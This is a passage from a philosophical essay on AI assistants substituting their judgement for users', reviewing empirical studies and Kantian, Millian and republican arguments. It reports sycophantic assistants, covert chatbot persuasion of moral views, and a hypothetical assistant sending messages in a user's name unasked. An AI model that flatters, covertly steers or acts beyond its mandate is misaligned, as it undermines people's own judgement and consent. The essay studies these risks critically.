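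If she surrendered in this sense, she would only have adopted a judgement. Surrender becomes will substitution when that judgement also determines what she does, as when she sends the letter unread. The standing instruction is closer to offloading if she worked out its conditions herself.

### Losing "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how AI advice affects whether people hold off answering a hard question. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that a language model was likely to get wrong.

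In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it. When the researchers repeated the experiment with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In a later experiment, access to AI raised participants' average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Financial incentives again helped only partly. When a right answer earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten cents and declining to answer cost nothing, people asked the AI less often and answered more accurately. But in an experiment that reminded people of these stakes before every question, they declined only 8% of the time with AI, compared with 41% without it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it. When no money was at stake in that experiment, people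 declined 1% of the time with the advice and 35% without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible reliance on a good tool can't explain this, because the tool was bad. That argument seems too quick, because the participants didn't know the tool was bad, and a person who has just received a plausible answer has some reason to stop saying "I don't know". The model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, was also unusually bad at answering questions about these films. The researchers tried three stronger models, which all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right.

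The experiments show that advice can change whether people answer at all, as well as what they answer. In a personal decision, it may be right to stay undecided for a while. If Ruth doesn't know on Wednesday whether she wants to move, another conversation with her father might help her more than a recommendation. A film quiz can't show whether an assistant's recommendation would cut that period short, and people don't have to live with a wrong answer in a quiz.

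### Advice on moral dilemmas

Moral questions are closer to Ruth's problem, because people can't look up the answer. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). Its answers were sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, depending on how the researchers worded the question. They then showed these answers to people in the United States and asked them to judge a trolley problem. In one version, the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path.

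People's judgements followed the advice, and in the bridge version the advice changed the majority view. It made little difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". Afterwards 80% said that they would have made the same judgement without the advice. But the judgements they said they would have made still differed according to which advice they had read, so many of them must have been mistaken about its influence. Fewer participants, 67%, thought that the others would have made the same judgement without advice.

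The researchers analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who correctly recalled who had advised them and what the advice was. They planned this restriction in advance, but it may exaggerate the effect if people who follow advice also remember it better.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl ran a second experiment, reported in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), to test whether ChatGPT's arguments had swayed people. They used the bridge version again and removed the argument from some of the answers, leaving only the recommendation. They analysed replies from 1,269 people, and the table shows how many thought it right to push the stranger.

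| Source and form of the advice | Advice to push | Advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78% | 19% |

The first row shows a version of the opposite-advice test. Each person was randomly assigned the advice they read, so at least 43 in 100 (70 minus 27) would have judged differently if they had read the opposite advice. Among people who saw no argument, at least 54 in 100 would have.

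The rows also bear on the reasons test. If people had accepted the advice because they weighed its reasons, it should have been less influential without them, but it wasn't. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find a dilemma unpleasant and welcome any way out of it. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits one odd result. People who followed ChatGPT's advice rated its moral authority lower than others rated the moral advisor's, yet they found the identical advice more plausible, perhaps because they were looking for a justification after the fact.

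The experiment took about five minutes, paid $1.25, and used a hypothetical bridge dilemma, so it doesn't show that people give away important moral decisions this easily. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in which ChatGPT's advice influenced moral decisions about as much as expert advice did. The advice had less influence on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions. It also affected some decisions outside morality, but advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect.

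The 2025 paper is a limited replication, because Krügel and colleagues ran the experiment in May 2023 with ChatGPT answers from December 2022. They report that newer versions recognised the trolley problem and no longer took a side. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to moral advice, but not what advice a current assistant would give.

### Do the changes last?

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) looked for effects that last beyond the conversation. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated, on a scale from one to nine, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics.

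The first chatbot argued for leniency if a person rated an act above five, and for strictness if they rated it below five. Among the 47 people who came back after two weeks, ratings targeted for leniency fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and were 6.81 at the follow-up. Among the 26 people whom the chatbot urged to judge an act more strictly, ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and were 4.67 at the follow-up. Ratings of the acts in the neutral conversations did not change significantly.

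Extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the middle when people give them a second time, even if nobody talks to them in between. The chatbot always pushed in that direction, so drift could explain the apparent effect. The neutral conversations are a weak check on this, since their acts already had average ratings near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but with so few participants it would be good to repeat the experiment. They also describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, although the ratings right after the conversation and at the end did not differ significantly.

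People liked the two chatbots equally and found them equally convincing, so the researchers infer that participants didn't notice the persuasion. This resembles the hidden influence that Xu and colleagues warn about. But the chatbot that persuaded people had been instructed to do so, which assistants normally aren't, and changing a rating of somebody else's conduct is very different from changing one's own life.

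*Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after twenty-minute conversations with it. The advice influenced them, which could be a good thing, but we have to look at the conversations to see whether they also stopped judging for themselves.

### One and a half million conversations

The largest study of such conversations, *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Its central concept is situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her values, or her actions are out of line with those values.

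The paper illustrates the definition with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to believe that the forest is only scrubland. It might press her into ranking economic need above nature when that is not her view. Or she might recognize the forest's value but run out of time and submit a public comment in which the assistant misstates her position. All three cases meet the definition even though she keeps her ability to think and write for herself, because the definition concerns what happens on a particular occasion rather than whether a person loses skills.

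Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a patient's position with a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and most of the information. That control creates a potential for disempowerment even if the doctor always acts as the patient would wish. The researchers rated each conversation on three scales from none to severe.

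| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | assistant flatters the user or lets a small error pass | assistant supports doubtful beliefs or gives biased information | assistant confirms delusions or fabricates information |
| Value judgement distortion | user occasionally asks for its opinion on values | user regularly treats it as the judge of right and wrong | user systematically hands over moral judgement |
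| Action distortion | user asks for direction on minor decisions | user regularly delegates significant but isolated decisions | user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

Value judgement distortion and action distortion are closest to will substitution, but they can include other cases and miss real ones. Ruth's standing instruction might count towards action distortion potential because she delegated a significant decision, even if she spent months on the conditions. The assistant that went through forty vacancies and showed her one would probably not be counted, since she never asked it what to do.

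Severe ratings were rare. The most common, for reality distortion potential, applied to 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe ratings for value judgement distortion potential and action distortion potential were less common, but each applied to more than one conversation in 10,000. At the 0.076% rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

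The rate varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with roughly 5% for society and culture and for health and wellness. The overall rate is low partly because software development, where the rate was under 1%, made up about 40% of all use.

### What handing over looks like

The researchers also had a model group similar conversations and summarise them. In conversations with value judgement distortion potential, users nearly always asked for a verdict, such as whether they had been wrong or whether a partner loved them. The assistant often gave a definite judgement of someone's character, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". It also often told users to leave without asking what they wanted from a relationship, and users rarely objected to its answers.

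In conversations with potential for action distortion, the assistant most often wrote a complete script for the user. In one group of conversations, it wrote romantic messages word for word, chose the emojis and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. Users came back after each reply for the next message. If Ruth told her father about the job in a letter she had not helped to write, the letter might be kind and well judged, but he would not be hearing from her in the way he thought he was.

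These summaries support the view that will substitution often happens through a person's own requests. But the people who made those requests weren't necessarily all worse off. Some may have asked for a wording, compared it with what they felt, and sent it because it was right. We can't tell from a reply of "perfect" whether the user thought about the message or was relieved to have one.

The researchers found that potential for disempowerment was more common when users treated the assistant as an authority, were strongly attached to it, depended on it in daily life, or were in distress. About one conversation in three hundred showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. People in that state may most need somebody to tell them what to do next, and the researchers accept that keeping them safe in the moment should come before concerns about empowerment.

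### Regret, and its absence

The researchers looked for disempowerment that had actually happened by checking for signs that a user had acted on a false belief or regretted following the assistant. They found such signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations and of action distortion in 0.018%, or about 270. In one group of about fifty cases, users had sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that the assistant had drafted or coached. Many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

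The December sample showed no case in which a user had actually made a distorted value judgement. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the count includes only users who recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation. Most people who regret a message have no reason to return and tell the assistant. If one case in twenty were reported this way, the true rate of action distortion would be 0.36% instead of the observed 0.018%.

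Distorted values are even harder to detect this way. Someone who regrets a message judges it by values she still holds. If the assistant has changed her values, she may look back on the decision and approve of it. The endorsement test has the same problem. The researchers did find signs of actual value judgement distortion in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate.

In that collection of over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with Anthropic's release of two new models, but it was gradual, and it also appeared when the high-risk subjects were examined separately. The researchers don't claim to know the cause. Assistants may have changed, users may have become more willing to confide in them, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

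### When users approve

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more favourably than conversations in general, for all three kinds of distortion. Where there were signs that a distortion had actually happened, ratings stayed above average if users had come to believe something false, but fell well below average for distorted value judgements and actions. This may be because people who hold a false belief don't know it, whereas the signs of distorted value judgements and actions often consisted of regret.

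The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply, but an experiment can make that comparison. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people who discussed personal conflicts with a sycophantic assistant, one that flatters and agrees, became less willing to repair the conflict. Yet they rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again than people who had talked to a less agreeable assistant.

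Approval matters because developers use it in training. In a common method, people compare replies and say which they prefer. Developers train a preference model to predict these choices, then train the assistant to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. If most people in Ruth's position prefer "Take the job" to a question about what matters to them, the preference model will learn to score verdicts higher. The assistant will then learn to give more verdicts, even if no developer wants it to.

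*Who's in Charge?* tested whether a real preference model has this tendency. The researchers created 360 artificial prompts that invited the assistant to take over, drew 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used another model to mark the replies that supported disempowerment. They then checked which replies the preference model selected as the number of options increased.

Suppose half of the replies are verdicts and the other half are questions. If the preference model always scored verdicts higher, the best of four replies would be a verdict 15 times in 16, since the only exception is when all four are questions. If it always scored verdicts lower, the best reply would be a verdict once in 16. If its scores didn't depend on whether a reply was a verdict, the share would stay at one half however many replies there were to choose from.

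Anthropic had trained this preference model to give high scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies, and selecting replies by those scores didn't substantially change the share that were disempowering. This suggests that this part of training would do little to remove will substitution, which is why the researchers want preference models to take empowerment into account. The test doesn't show that training creates the problem. The marking was also noisy, and two replies with the same advice sometimes got different marks because one added "but you know best".

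A high rating also doesn't prove that users are making a mistake. The paper allows that it may reflect a lasting wish to defer, and some people may have good reasons for it. A thumbs-up at the end of a conversation doesn't show whether the person would still give it a year later.

### How far to trust the rates

The most basic limit is that the 8% figure for relationship conversations counts potential harm, not actual harm. It includes people who asked for a verdict, thought about it and ignored it, as well as cases where the assistant merely supported a doubtful belief, which may not have affected any decision. The figure therefore doesn't mean that an assistant took over one relationship decision in twelve.

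Claude models also rated the conversations. The researchers compared Claude Opus 4.5's ratings with human ratings and found that over 95% were within one severity level. That is a generous standard for a scale with only four levels. If a person rates a conversation mild and the model rates it moderate, the ratings meet the standard, but the difference changes the share of conversations counted as moderate or severe.

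Classification mistakes matter most where the reported rates are lowest. If the model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in two thousand as severe reality distortion, those mistakes would make up 0.05% of all conversations, or about two-thirds of the reported 0.076%. The researchers suggest that their figures for actual disempowerment are probably a lower bound, because so much regret goes unrecorded. That is likely, but false alarms would raise the figures, and the researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

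The sample comes from one company's users in one week. Other assistants attract different people and answer differently, so their rates could be higher or lower. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic. They published results unfavourable to its product, as well as their rating prompts, so other companies could run the same analysis. Outsiders would need access to the private conversations to check these particular rates.

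### Following the same people for longer

The studies so far do not show whether people who use an assistant for years gradually stop deciding for themselves. *Who's in Charge?* analysed each conversation separately, so it could not track how one person changed across conversations. Shaw and Nave observed people in a single session, and Teng and colleagues followed participants for about two weeks.

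Longer experiments have mostly measured how people feel. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long study in which an assistant designed to build a relationship improved people's mood in the moment. This benefit faded with repeated use, and the assistant didn't improve their psychological and social health. *Tailored to you* cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which repeated exposure to sycophantic advice affected how satisfied people were with their social lives. People can be content or miserable whether or not an assistant makes their decisions, so these results don't show how often advice displaces their own judgement.

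A more direct study would recruit people who face a real decision and ask what they are inclined to do before any assistant is involved. One group would then get an assistant that recommends an option, another would get one that only asks questions, and a third would get no assistant. Researchers would record what people chose and why, and ask them again a year later. They would also need to test how the same people handle a new decision without help, because someone might be happy with every choice and still have become unable to make one alone.

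Such a study could not use the method that gave the puzzle experiments such clear results. Shaw and Nave could plant wrong answers because they knew the right ones and a mistake did participants almost no harm. No researcher knows the right answer to Ruth's question, and it would be hard to justify choosing at random whether to tell her to leave her father.

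## What is lost if the AI system would have chosen better?

Suppose that Ruth, left to herself, would have turned the job down. Her assistant predicts this, and also that she would be happier if she went. It tells her to take the job and attaches a letter of resignation, which she sends without reading. A year later she reports that her life is better than it would have been at home, judged by what she cared about before she left. Suppose also that this was not luck, and that the assistant does just as well with her flats, doctors and boyfriends.

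Nobody could confirm all this in real life, since Ruth has lived only one of the two lives. But the case is useful because it removes a common reason for leaving people's decisions to them, namely that others will decide wrongly. Fahmy, in *Kantian Perspectives*, a chapter on the ethics of paternalism, reports that some philosophers oppose paternalism because even a well-meaning outsider rarely knows enough about another person's good to promote it. This objection does not apply to an adviser that is always right. If welfare were all that mattered, we should presumably welcome such advisers. Sunstein (2025), in *Brave New World?*, argues that the real systems he calls choice engines might significantly increase welfare.

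Four arguments for limits still apply when the system chooses well. They differ in whether they justify a ban on some systems or a duty for developers, or only give users a reason to be careful.

### The right to choose badly

In his 1793 essay *Theory and Practice*, Kant holds that nobody may compel him to be happy in the way they think best. He imagines a government that cares for its subjects as a father cares for his children. The subjects would have to rely on its judgement about how they should be happy, and on its kindness in wanting them to be happy at all. Kant calls this the greatest conceivable despotism.

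Kant was writing about states, which can use force, but Fahmy applies his ethics to individuals as well. In outline, the argument is:

1. A competent adult has authority over her own life, including her goals and the means she uses to reach them, as long as neither is immoral.
2. She has this authority because she is a moral agent, however well or badly she reasons.
3. Anyone who settles such a matter for her without her consent, because they trust their own judgement more than hers, disregards that authority.
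4. So they wrong her, even if she ends up better off.

In Fahmy's example, a smoker wants to quit but keeps failing, so a friend hides and destroys his cigarettes. The two agree completely about what would be good for him. Fahmy still thinks the friend treats him merely as a means to his own ends, because she acts without his consent and keeps her plan secret, presumably expecting him to object. If she had offered to do this and he had accepted, she would not have wronged him, because she would not have been substituting her judgement for his.

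Sarah Conly, a philosopher who defends coercive laws against self-harming choices, challenges this argument. Research in psychology suggests that people reason badly in predictable ways. Conly asks why it is more respectful to let someone wreck her own plans than to stop her.

Fahmy answers that a person's claim to respect doesn't depend on reasoning well, so evidence of bad reasoning can't weaken it. This mostly restates the second premise, and someone who thinks that people matter because their lives can go well or badly may not accept it. But we accept similar claims elsewhere. Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that in a democracy everyone ought to have a vote, regardless of how they have used it before. We also think that a woman with two failed marriages has as much right as anyone else to choose a third husband.

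Conly would correct only the means people choose, not their goals, and an AI system may have difficulty keeping to that limit. In *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, Hofmann (2026) calls interference with means weak paternalism and interference with goals strong paternalism. The philosopher Michael Kühler has argued that AI health apps can exercise neither kind, because they can't tell whether a user wants health for its own sake or as a means to something else. Hofmann disagrees, because AI systems already predict people's preferences and intentions.

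But predicting what someone will choose doesn't always show why they'll choose it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life and ignored quality of life. The ranking assumes a goal that some patients don't share, even though it looks like advice about means. A patient might prefer a shorter life with less time in hospital.

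Even if interfering wrongs Ruth, a large enough benefit might justify it. Laitinen and Sahlgren treat the duty to respect autonomy as weighty but not absolute. They suggest that well-meant steering has to meet at least four conditions:

- Without it, the person would face a substantial and preventable harm or loss of benefit.
- It is highly likely to prevent that harm or loss.
- The likely benefits outweigh the risks and harms of interfering.
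- No less restrictive method would work.

An assistant that is always right could easily meet the first two. It would usually fail the last, because it could tell Ruth why it expects her to be happier in the new city and let her think about it. The case for steering her is serious only if she would hear good reasons and still refuse. But then the assistant would be overruling an answer she had thought about, which is the kind of interference that is most clearly wrong according to the respect argument.

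It is also unclear who would be showing disrespect. Hofmann observes that there seems to be no *pater*, or father, in algorithmic paternalism, since no intentional agent is behind each piece of advice. Kühler holds that the AI system itself is the paternalising party, and that we can't trace the problem back to its engineers. But if disrespect is an attitude, a system without attitudes can't disrespect Ruth.

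That doesn't excuse the people who build the program. A developer might design an assistant to leave out vacancies near home because users like Ruth would choose them and be less happy. He has then decided to overrule those users, even though he has never heard of Ruth. The respect argument therefore supports a duty on developers not to steer people without their agreement, even out of kindness. If consent removes the wrong, the argument doesn't support banning systems that decide for people who ask them to.

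The argument also barely applies to the unread letter, because nobody made Ruth send it. At most, she failed to respect herself, which Laitinen and Sahlgren count as a failing too. But they go further in their list of norms for AI systems, writing that a system should discourage even willing deference. Respect for Ruth's choices can't easily justify that norm, since she chose to defer.

### Practice in choosing

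In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill gives a better justification for discouraging deference when he asks why people shouldn't simply follow custom. He grants that custom deserves some deference, because it records what others have learned. But their experience may have been too narrow, or they may have misinterpreted it. Their conclusions may also be correct but not suit someone whose character or circumstances are unusual. And even if a custom is good and suits a person, following it merely because it is the custom develops none of that person's distinctively human qualities.

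If we replace custom with Ruth's assistant, the worries about error and fit disappear, because we have assumed that its advice is right for her, but the worry about her development remains. Mill holds that people exercise perception, judgement and moral preference only in making a choice, and that these abilities, like muscles, improve only with use. He also holds that developing them is part of what makes a life go well. He admits that a person might be "guided in some good path" without using them, but asks "what will be his comparative worth as a human being?" On his view, someone who lets an assistant choose everything for her loses something good, even if every choice succeeds.

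His list of abilities includes the firmness and self-control to hold to a decision, so Ruth would lose practice in committing herself as well as in judging what is best.

But people give up skills all the time, and often gain by it. Few drivers miss reading paper maps. Laitinen and Sahlgren, drawing on the philosopher John Danaher, note that delegating a task can make time for more meaningful ones. If Ruth stops agonising about jobs, she may have more evenings for the violin, which also takes judgement and self-control.

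Danaher answers by asking what role the task plays in a person's life, whether she may one day have to manage without help, and whether the loss spreads to other areas. Map reading is a fairly isolated skill, but Ruth needs to work out what matters to her when she chooses a job, quarrels with a friend, or decides whether to trust her assistant. In *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, Green fears a world in which people still have wants but can't satisfy any of them without AI. He adds that if AI distorts our means, we should expect it to distort our ends as well.

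There is little evidence for losses this broad. Hofmann cites research in which endoscopists became less skilled at assessing cancer after using AI in colonoscopies. That is a reason to worry about expert skills that people practise daily, but it doesn't show that someone who asks an assistant about jobs becomes worse at running her life. Major personal decisions are also poor practice in one respect, because they are rare and we seldom learn how the alternative would have gone.

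Even if the loss is real, we have to compare it with the benefit. On Fahmy's reading of Kant, developing one's moral abilities ranks above happiness, so a comfortable life couldn't make up for stunting them. Mill treats the free development of individuality as one of the main ingredients of well-being. This makes his argument easier to accept but weaker in the test case, because a large enough gain in the other ingredients could outweigh the loss. If a woman is about to marry a violent man, it would be absurd to keep quiet because she needs practice in choosing.

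Mill's argument mainly gives users a reason to be careful about how often they hand over decisions. Sending a single letter unread will hardly affect Ruth's judgement, but making a habit of it might. Developers have a weaker duty not to encourage the habit, partly because they may be able to see a pattern in their records that a user doesn't notice. This duty is stronger when the users are children, who are still learning to govern their own lives.

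The argument doesn't easily support a ban for adults. Mill's chapter starts from the claim that people should be free to act on their opinions at their own risk, and Ruth's opinion may be that her assistant knows best.

### Apologies, promises and declarations of love

After the move, Ruth forgets her father's seventy-ninth birthday. Her assistant notices, calculates that an apology would repair the damage, and sends one in her name with flowers. Her father is delighted, and they get on better than they have for years. Ruth later says that the assistant chose well again, but it is doubtful whether she has apologised.

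According to the argument from authorship, some acts have value partly because of who performs them. Ruth's father learns from her apology that she understands how she hurt him. Someone she loves learns from her declaration what she feels, and her promise matters because she has bound herself to keep it. The argument's second premise is that if an assistant decides whether she says these things and what she says, her words only seem to show what she understands, feels or has committed herself to. They therefore lack part of their value, however well the assistant chose them.

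Mill comes close to this thought when he imagines machines in human form that build houses, try legal cases and even say prayers. He concludes only that exchanging people for such machines would be a considerable loss. He doesn't discuss how these examples differ. A machine could build a real house, but it is far from clear that the words it recites would count as a prayer when nobody is praying.

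However, people often borrow words for these occasions. Couples marry with vows that someone else wrote centuries ago, and nobody thinks this makes their promises less binding. A shy man might copy a love letter from a book and mean every line.

These examples show that the person needn't write the words. The couple know what the vows say and decide to make them. Similarly, if Ruth realises that she has hurt her father, asks the assistant for help, and recognises what she feels in the draft, the apology is hers. Her father may still be disappointed if he finds out, because he had imagined her struggling to find the words herself. How much that matters depends on what people expect of one another, which may change as assistants become common.

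The apology that Ruth never saw is a clearer case. Even if the assistant had correctly predicted that she would want to apologise after some thought, the apology would be no better, because she still wouldn't have made it. Similarly, a correct prediction that she will make a promise doesn't yet bind her to keep it. This may be part of what users in *Who's in Charge?* meant when they regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted and said "it wasn't me".

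In the test case, we measured success by Ruth's later report. That measure misses the loss to her father in this example, who thinks he has received something that he hasn't.

This argument applies to only some acts. A buyer can let an agent agree to the price of a flat, because the seller wants the money and doesn't care how the buyer decided. Ruth's new employer probably doesn't care how she decided either. Her father, though, might reasonably mind if the assistant had decided whether she would move away from him.

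In those cases, users have a strong reason to be careful, and developers have a modest duty. For example, an assistant could require users to read a personal message before it sends it. Banning assistants from drafting such messages would go too far, since it would take help away from people who know what they mean but can't find the words.

### Who controls the adviser?

Ruth's assistant belongs to a company, so her trust in the assistant gives the company power over her. Republicans in political philosophy (unrelated to the American party) hold that being subject to arbitrary power makes a person unfree, even if the holder never uses it. The usual example is a slave who can do as he likes, but only because his kind master lets him.

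*Digital Domination* (2025) quotes a definition by Philip Pettit, a leading republican. On his account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices that the other is in a position to make. Applied to Ruth, the argument is:

1. Ruth does what the assistant advises, whatever it advises.
2. The company can change the advice whenever it likes, without telling her or answering to her.
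3. Anyone who can interfere in a person's choices at will and with impunity dominates her, even if they never do so.
4. So the company dominates Ruth, however good its advice has been.

*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) defines the same relation more formally. Agent *j* dominates agent *i* if *j* has enough power over *i*'s information or circumstances that, when *j* wants *i* to choose an option *b*, *i* chooses it regardless of how *b* relates to *i*'s values. The paper adds that the main concern in such cases is whether the influence is legitimate, and that who benefits matters much less.

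This is close to the opposite-advice test. The hidden routine example showed that this test can mislead us about who made a decision, but it is a good guide to who could have controlled the decision. Whoever installed the routine had power over Ruth, even though the routine never ran.

On the rival view, only actual interference makes people unfree. *Digital Domination* cites Carter (2008) for arguments on that side. Someone who holds this view could argue that the company's unused power takes nothing away from Ruth, and that she has no reason to care about it if the company is very unlikely to abuse it.

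One reply is that Ruth has no control over how likely this is. A new owner or a contract with a recruitment firm could change the advice overnight, and someone who sends letters without reading them would be slow to notice. The subjects Kant described were in a similar position, because their happiness depended on their ruler staying kind. But this reply treats the power as a risk, which the rival view can also take into account. A strict republican has to say that Ruth would be unfree even if there were no risk, which is harder to believe.

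Another objection is that Ruth can stop listening. Danaher, whom Laitinen and Sahlgren quote with approval, says that "we are not slaves to AI assistance" and that no legal or moral duty compels us to use it. This is an important difference from the slave's position, because the company has power over Ruth only while she defers. The argument therefore depends heavily on its first premise, which is more likely to be true if years of deferring have weakened her judgement, as Mill would expect, and less likely if she can easily get a second opinion or switch assistants.

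*Digital Domination* calls the remedy "antipower", which gives people power in return over those who govern their lives. For an assistant, this might involve independent inspection, public rules about what it may recommend, and disclosure of any payments from employers. The argument supports making these measures duties for developers, and it suggests that the law should enforce them, because a company that can withdraw its promise to behave well at any time has as much power as before.

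This argument comes closest to supporting a prohibition, but only on unaccountable control, not on good advice. The argument would hardly apply if Ruth ran the program on her own computer and nobody else could change it, even if she always obeyed it.

### Doctors, priests and friends

People have always relied on advice from doctors, priests and friends, often without understanding the reasons for it. If that is acceptable, objecting to the same reliance on an AI system may seem arbitrary.

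But people have objected to human advisers too. In his 1784 essay *What Is Enlightenment?*, Kant complains about people who let a book think for them, a pastor act as their conscience and a physician prescribe their diet. "I have no need to think, if only I can pay," he writes in the voice of such a person. *Kant on Enlightenment*, a chapter written for the *Oxford Handbook of Kant*, argues that this is too drastic as a criticism of relying on experts, since dividing up the work is efficient and so it makes sense to pay a dietician. The chapter is more favorable to the view that we shouldn't entrust our conscience to others, or leave certain kinds of critical assessment to a book.

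That seems right, and it applies equally to AI systems. Ruth can let an assistant or a lawyer tell her what her contract says about notice, but she has much less reason to let either decide whether she owes it to her father to stay.

Medicine is also an awkward precedent because, according to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, doctors have spent the past few decades moving away from paternalism. In one newer model, the doctor provides information and the patient provides the values. In another, the doctor helps the patient identify her values, and in a third they deliberate together. These models resemble the first three versions of Ruth's job offer, in which the assistant lists facts, asks questions, or recommends an option and gives reasons. The practice of consulting doctors therefore supports letting AI systems advise people, but gives little support to letting them choose for people.

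AI advisers also differ from human ones in several ways that could matter morally. Hofmann thinks algorithmic paternalism fits the traditional categories and isn't entirely new, but is unusually pervasive, complex and obscure. He thinks whether a given instance is good or bad depends on the context, and he doesn't conclude that people should avoid AI.

One difference is that an assistant is always available. In Code & Cure's *The Autonomy Illusion*, a podcast episode about Hofmann's article, a doctor says that talking with a friend may leave her uncertain, which she considers good. A chatbot gives her a confident answer even at two in the morning. Constant availability matters most for the development argument. If Ruth sees her priest on Sundays, she has to manage by herself for the rest of the week, whereas an assistant can answer every question before she has tried to answer it herself.

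Personalisation is harder to judge. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that a recommendation remains a recommendation even if a system personalises and continuously updates it. They attribute the danger to related problems such as secrecy. This seems correct, since a friend's advice is also personal, and usually better for that reason. But personalisation can make secrecy worse. Everyone in church hears the same sermon and can argue about it afterwards. If an assistant privately gives Ruth and her neighbour different advice, neither can easily tell whether the difference reflects their needs or the company's interests. Hofmann similarly asks how we can know that a system serves the user's interest and not its developer's.

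If the assistant wrongs Ruth, her loss is no greater because it has a million other users. But advising so many people may affect what they learn from one another. Mill wanted "different experiments of living" because people find out which ways of life are good by seeing others try them. If one assistant advised everybody in Ruth's position to move, each of them might be better off, but fewer people would discover what staying could have been like. The assistant's developers would then have less evidence to check its advice against.

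Common ownership matters most for domination. A friend who gives Ruth bad advice has to face her afterwards and may need her advice next month. A doctor usually answers to a professional body and can lose his licence. Even if all of Ruth's friends were foolish, no single owner could change what they told her, or what everyone else's friends were saying on the same day. The closest human precedent is probably a church with one doctrine and a priest in every village. Anyone who objects to such a church having unchecked power over its members' decisions has the same reason to object when a company has that power.

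## Are there choices that no adviser can make for a person?

So far we have supposed that one job was better for Ruth and that her assistant knew which. But some choices may have no better option. Suppose Ruth knows all the relevant facts about both jobs. The new one offers more interesting work, and her current one keeps her near her father. After weeks of thought, she judges that neither is better.

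It is tempting to conclude that the jobs are equally good. Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to show that this doesn't follow:

1. Neither job is better for Ruth than the other.
2. The new firm raises its offer by £500 a year, which makes the offer slightly better than it was.
3. The improved offer still isn't better for her than staying.
4. If the two jobs had been equally good, any improvement to one would have made it better than the other.
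5. So the two jobs were not equally good.

If Ruth were choosing between two identical flats, £500 off the rent of one would settle the choice. It would be strange if the same sum settled whether she should live near her father.

In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that options like these are "on a par". They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. In *Human in the Loop!*, a chapter on AI, she adds that such options differ in quality but lie in the same neighbourhood of value overall. If the new job paid ten times as much, it might be outside that neighbourhood and simply be better.

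A hard choice in this sense need not be painful. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with Chang, excludes choices where the right option is merely difficult to face. A woman who knows that she must leave a violent husband may find leaving agonising, but her reasons already settle what she should do.

### Committing to an option

Chang thinks that people can still choose rationally when their reasons don't settle the matter. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) describes two ways she proposes for doing so. People can commit to an option by putting themselves behind some feature of it, which gives them a new reason to choose it. Or they can drift, which means intentionally choosing an option without standing behind anything in particular.

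Suppose Ruth commits to being a daughter who lives nearby. On Chang's view, her commitment makes living near her father count for more, rather than revealing that he mattered more all along. Staying has therefore become the better choice for her.

Chang thinks people can create reasons by committing to an option only when the reasons they already have are on a par, so Ruth couldn't make a dreadful job worth taking by committing to it. A sceptic may still object that people can't usually create reasons by wanting them, and think that Ruth was only finding out what she cared about. But the sceptic can accept that more facts about the jobs wouldn't have settled the question, and that at some point Ruth had to resolve to go or stay.

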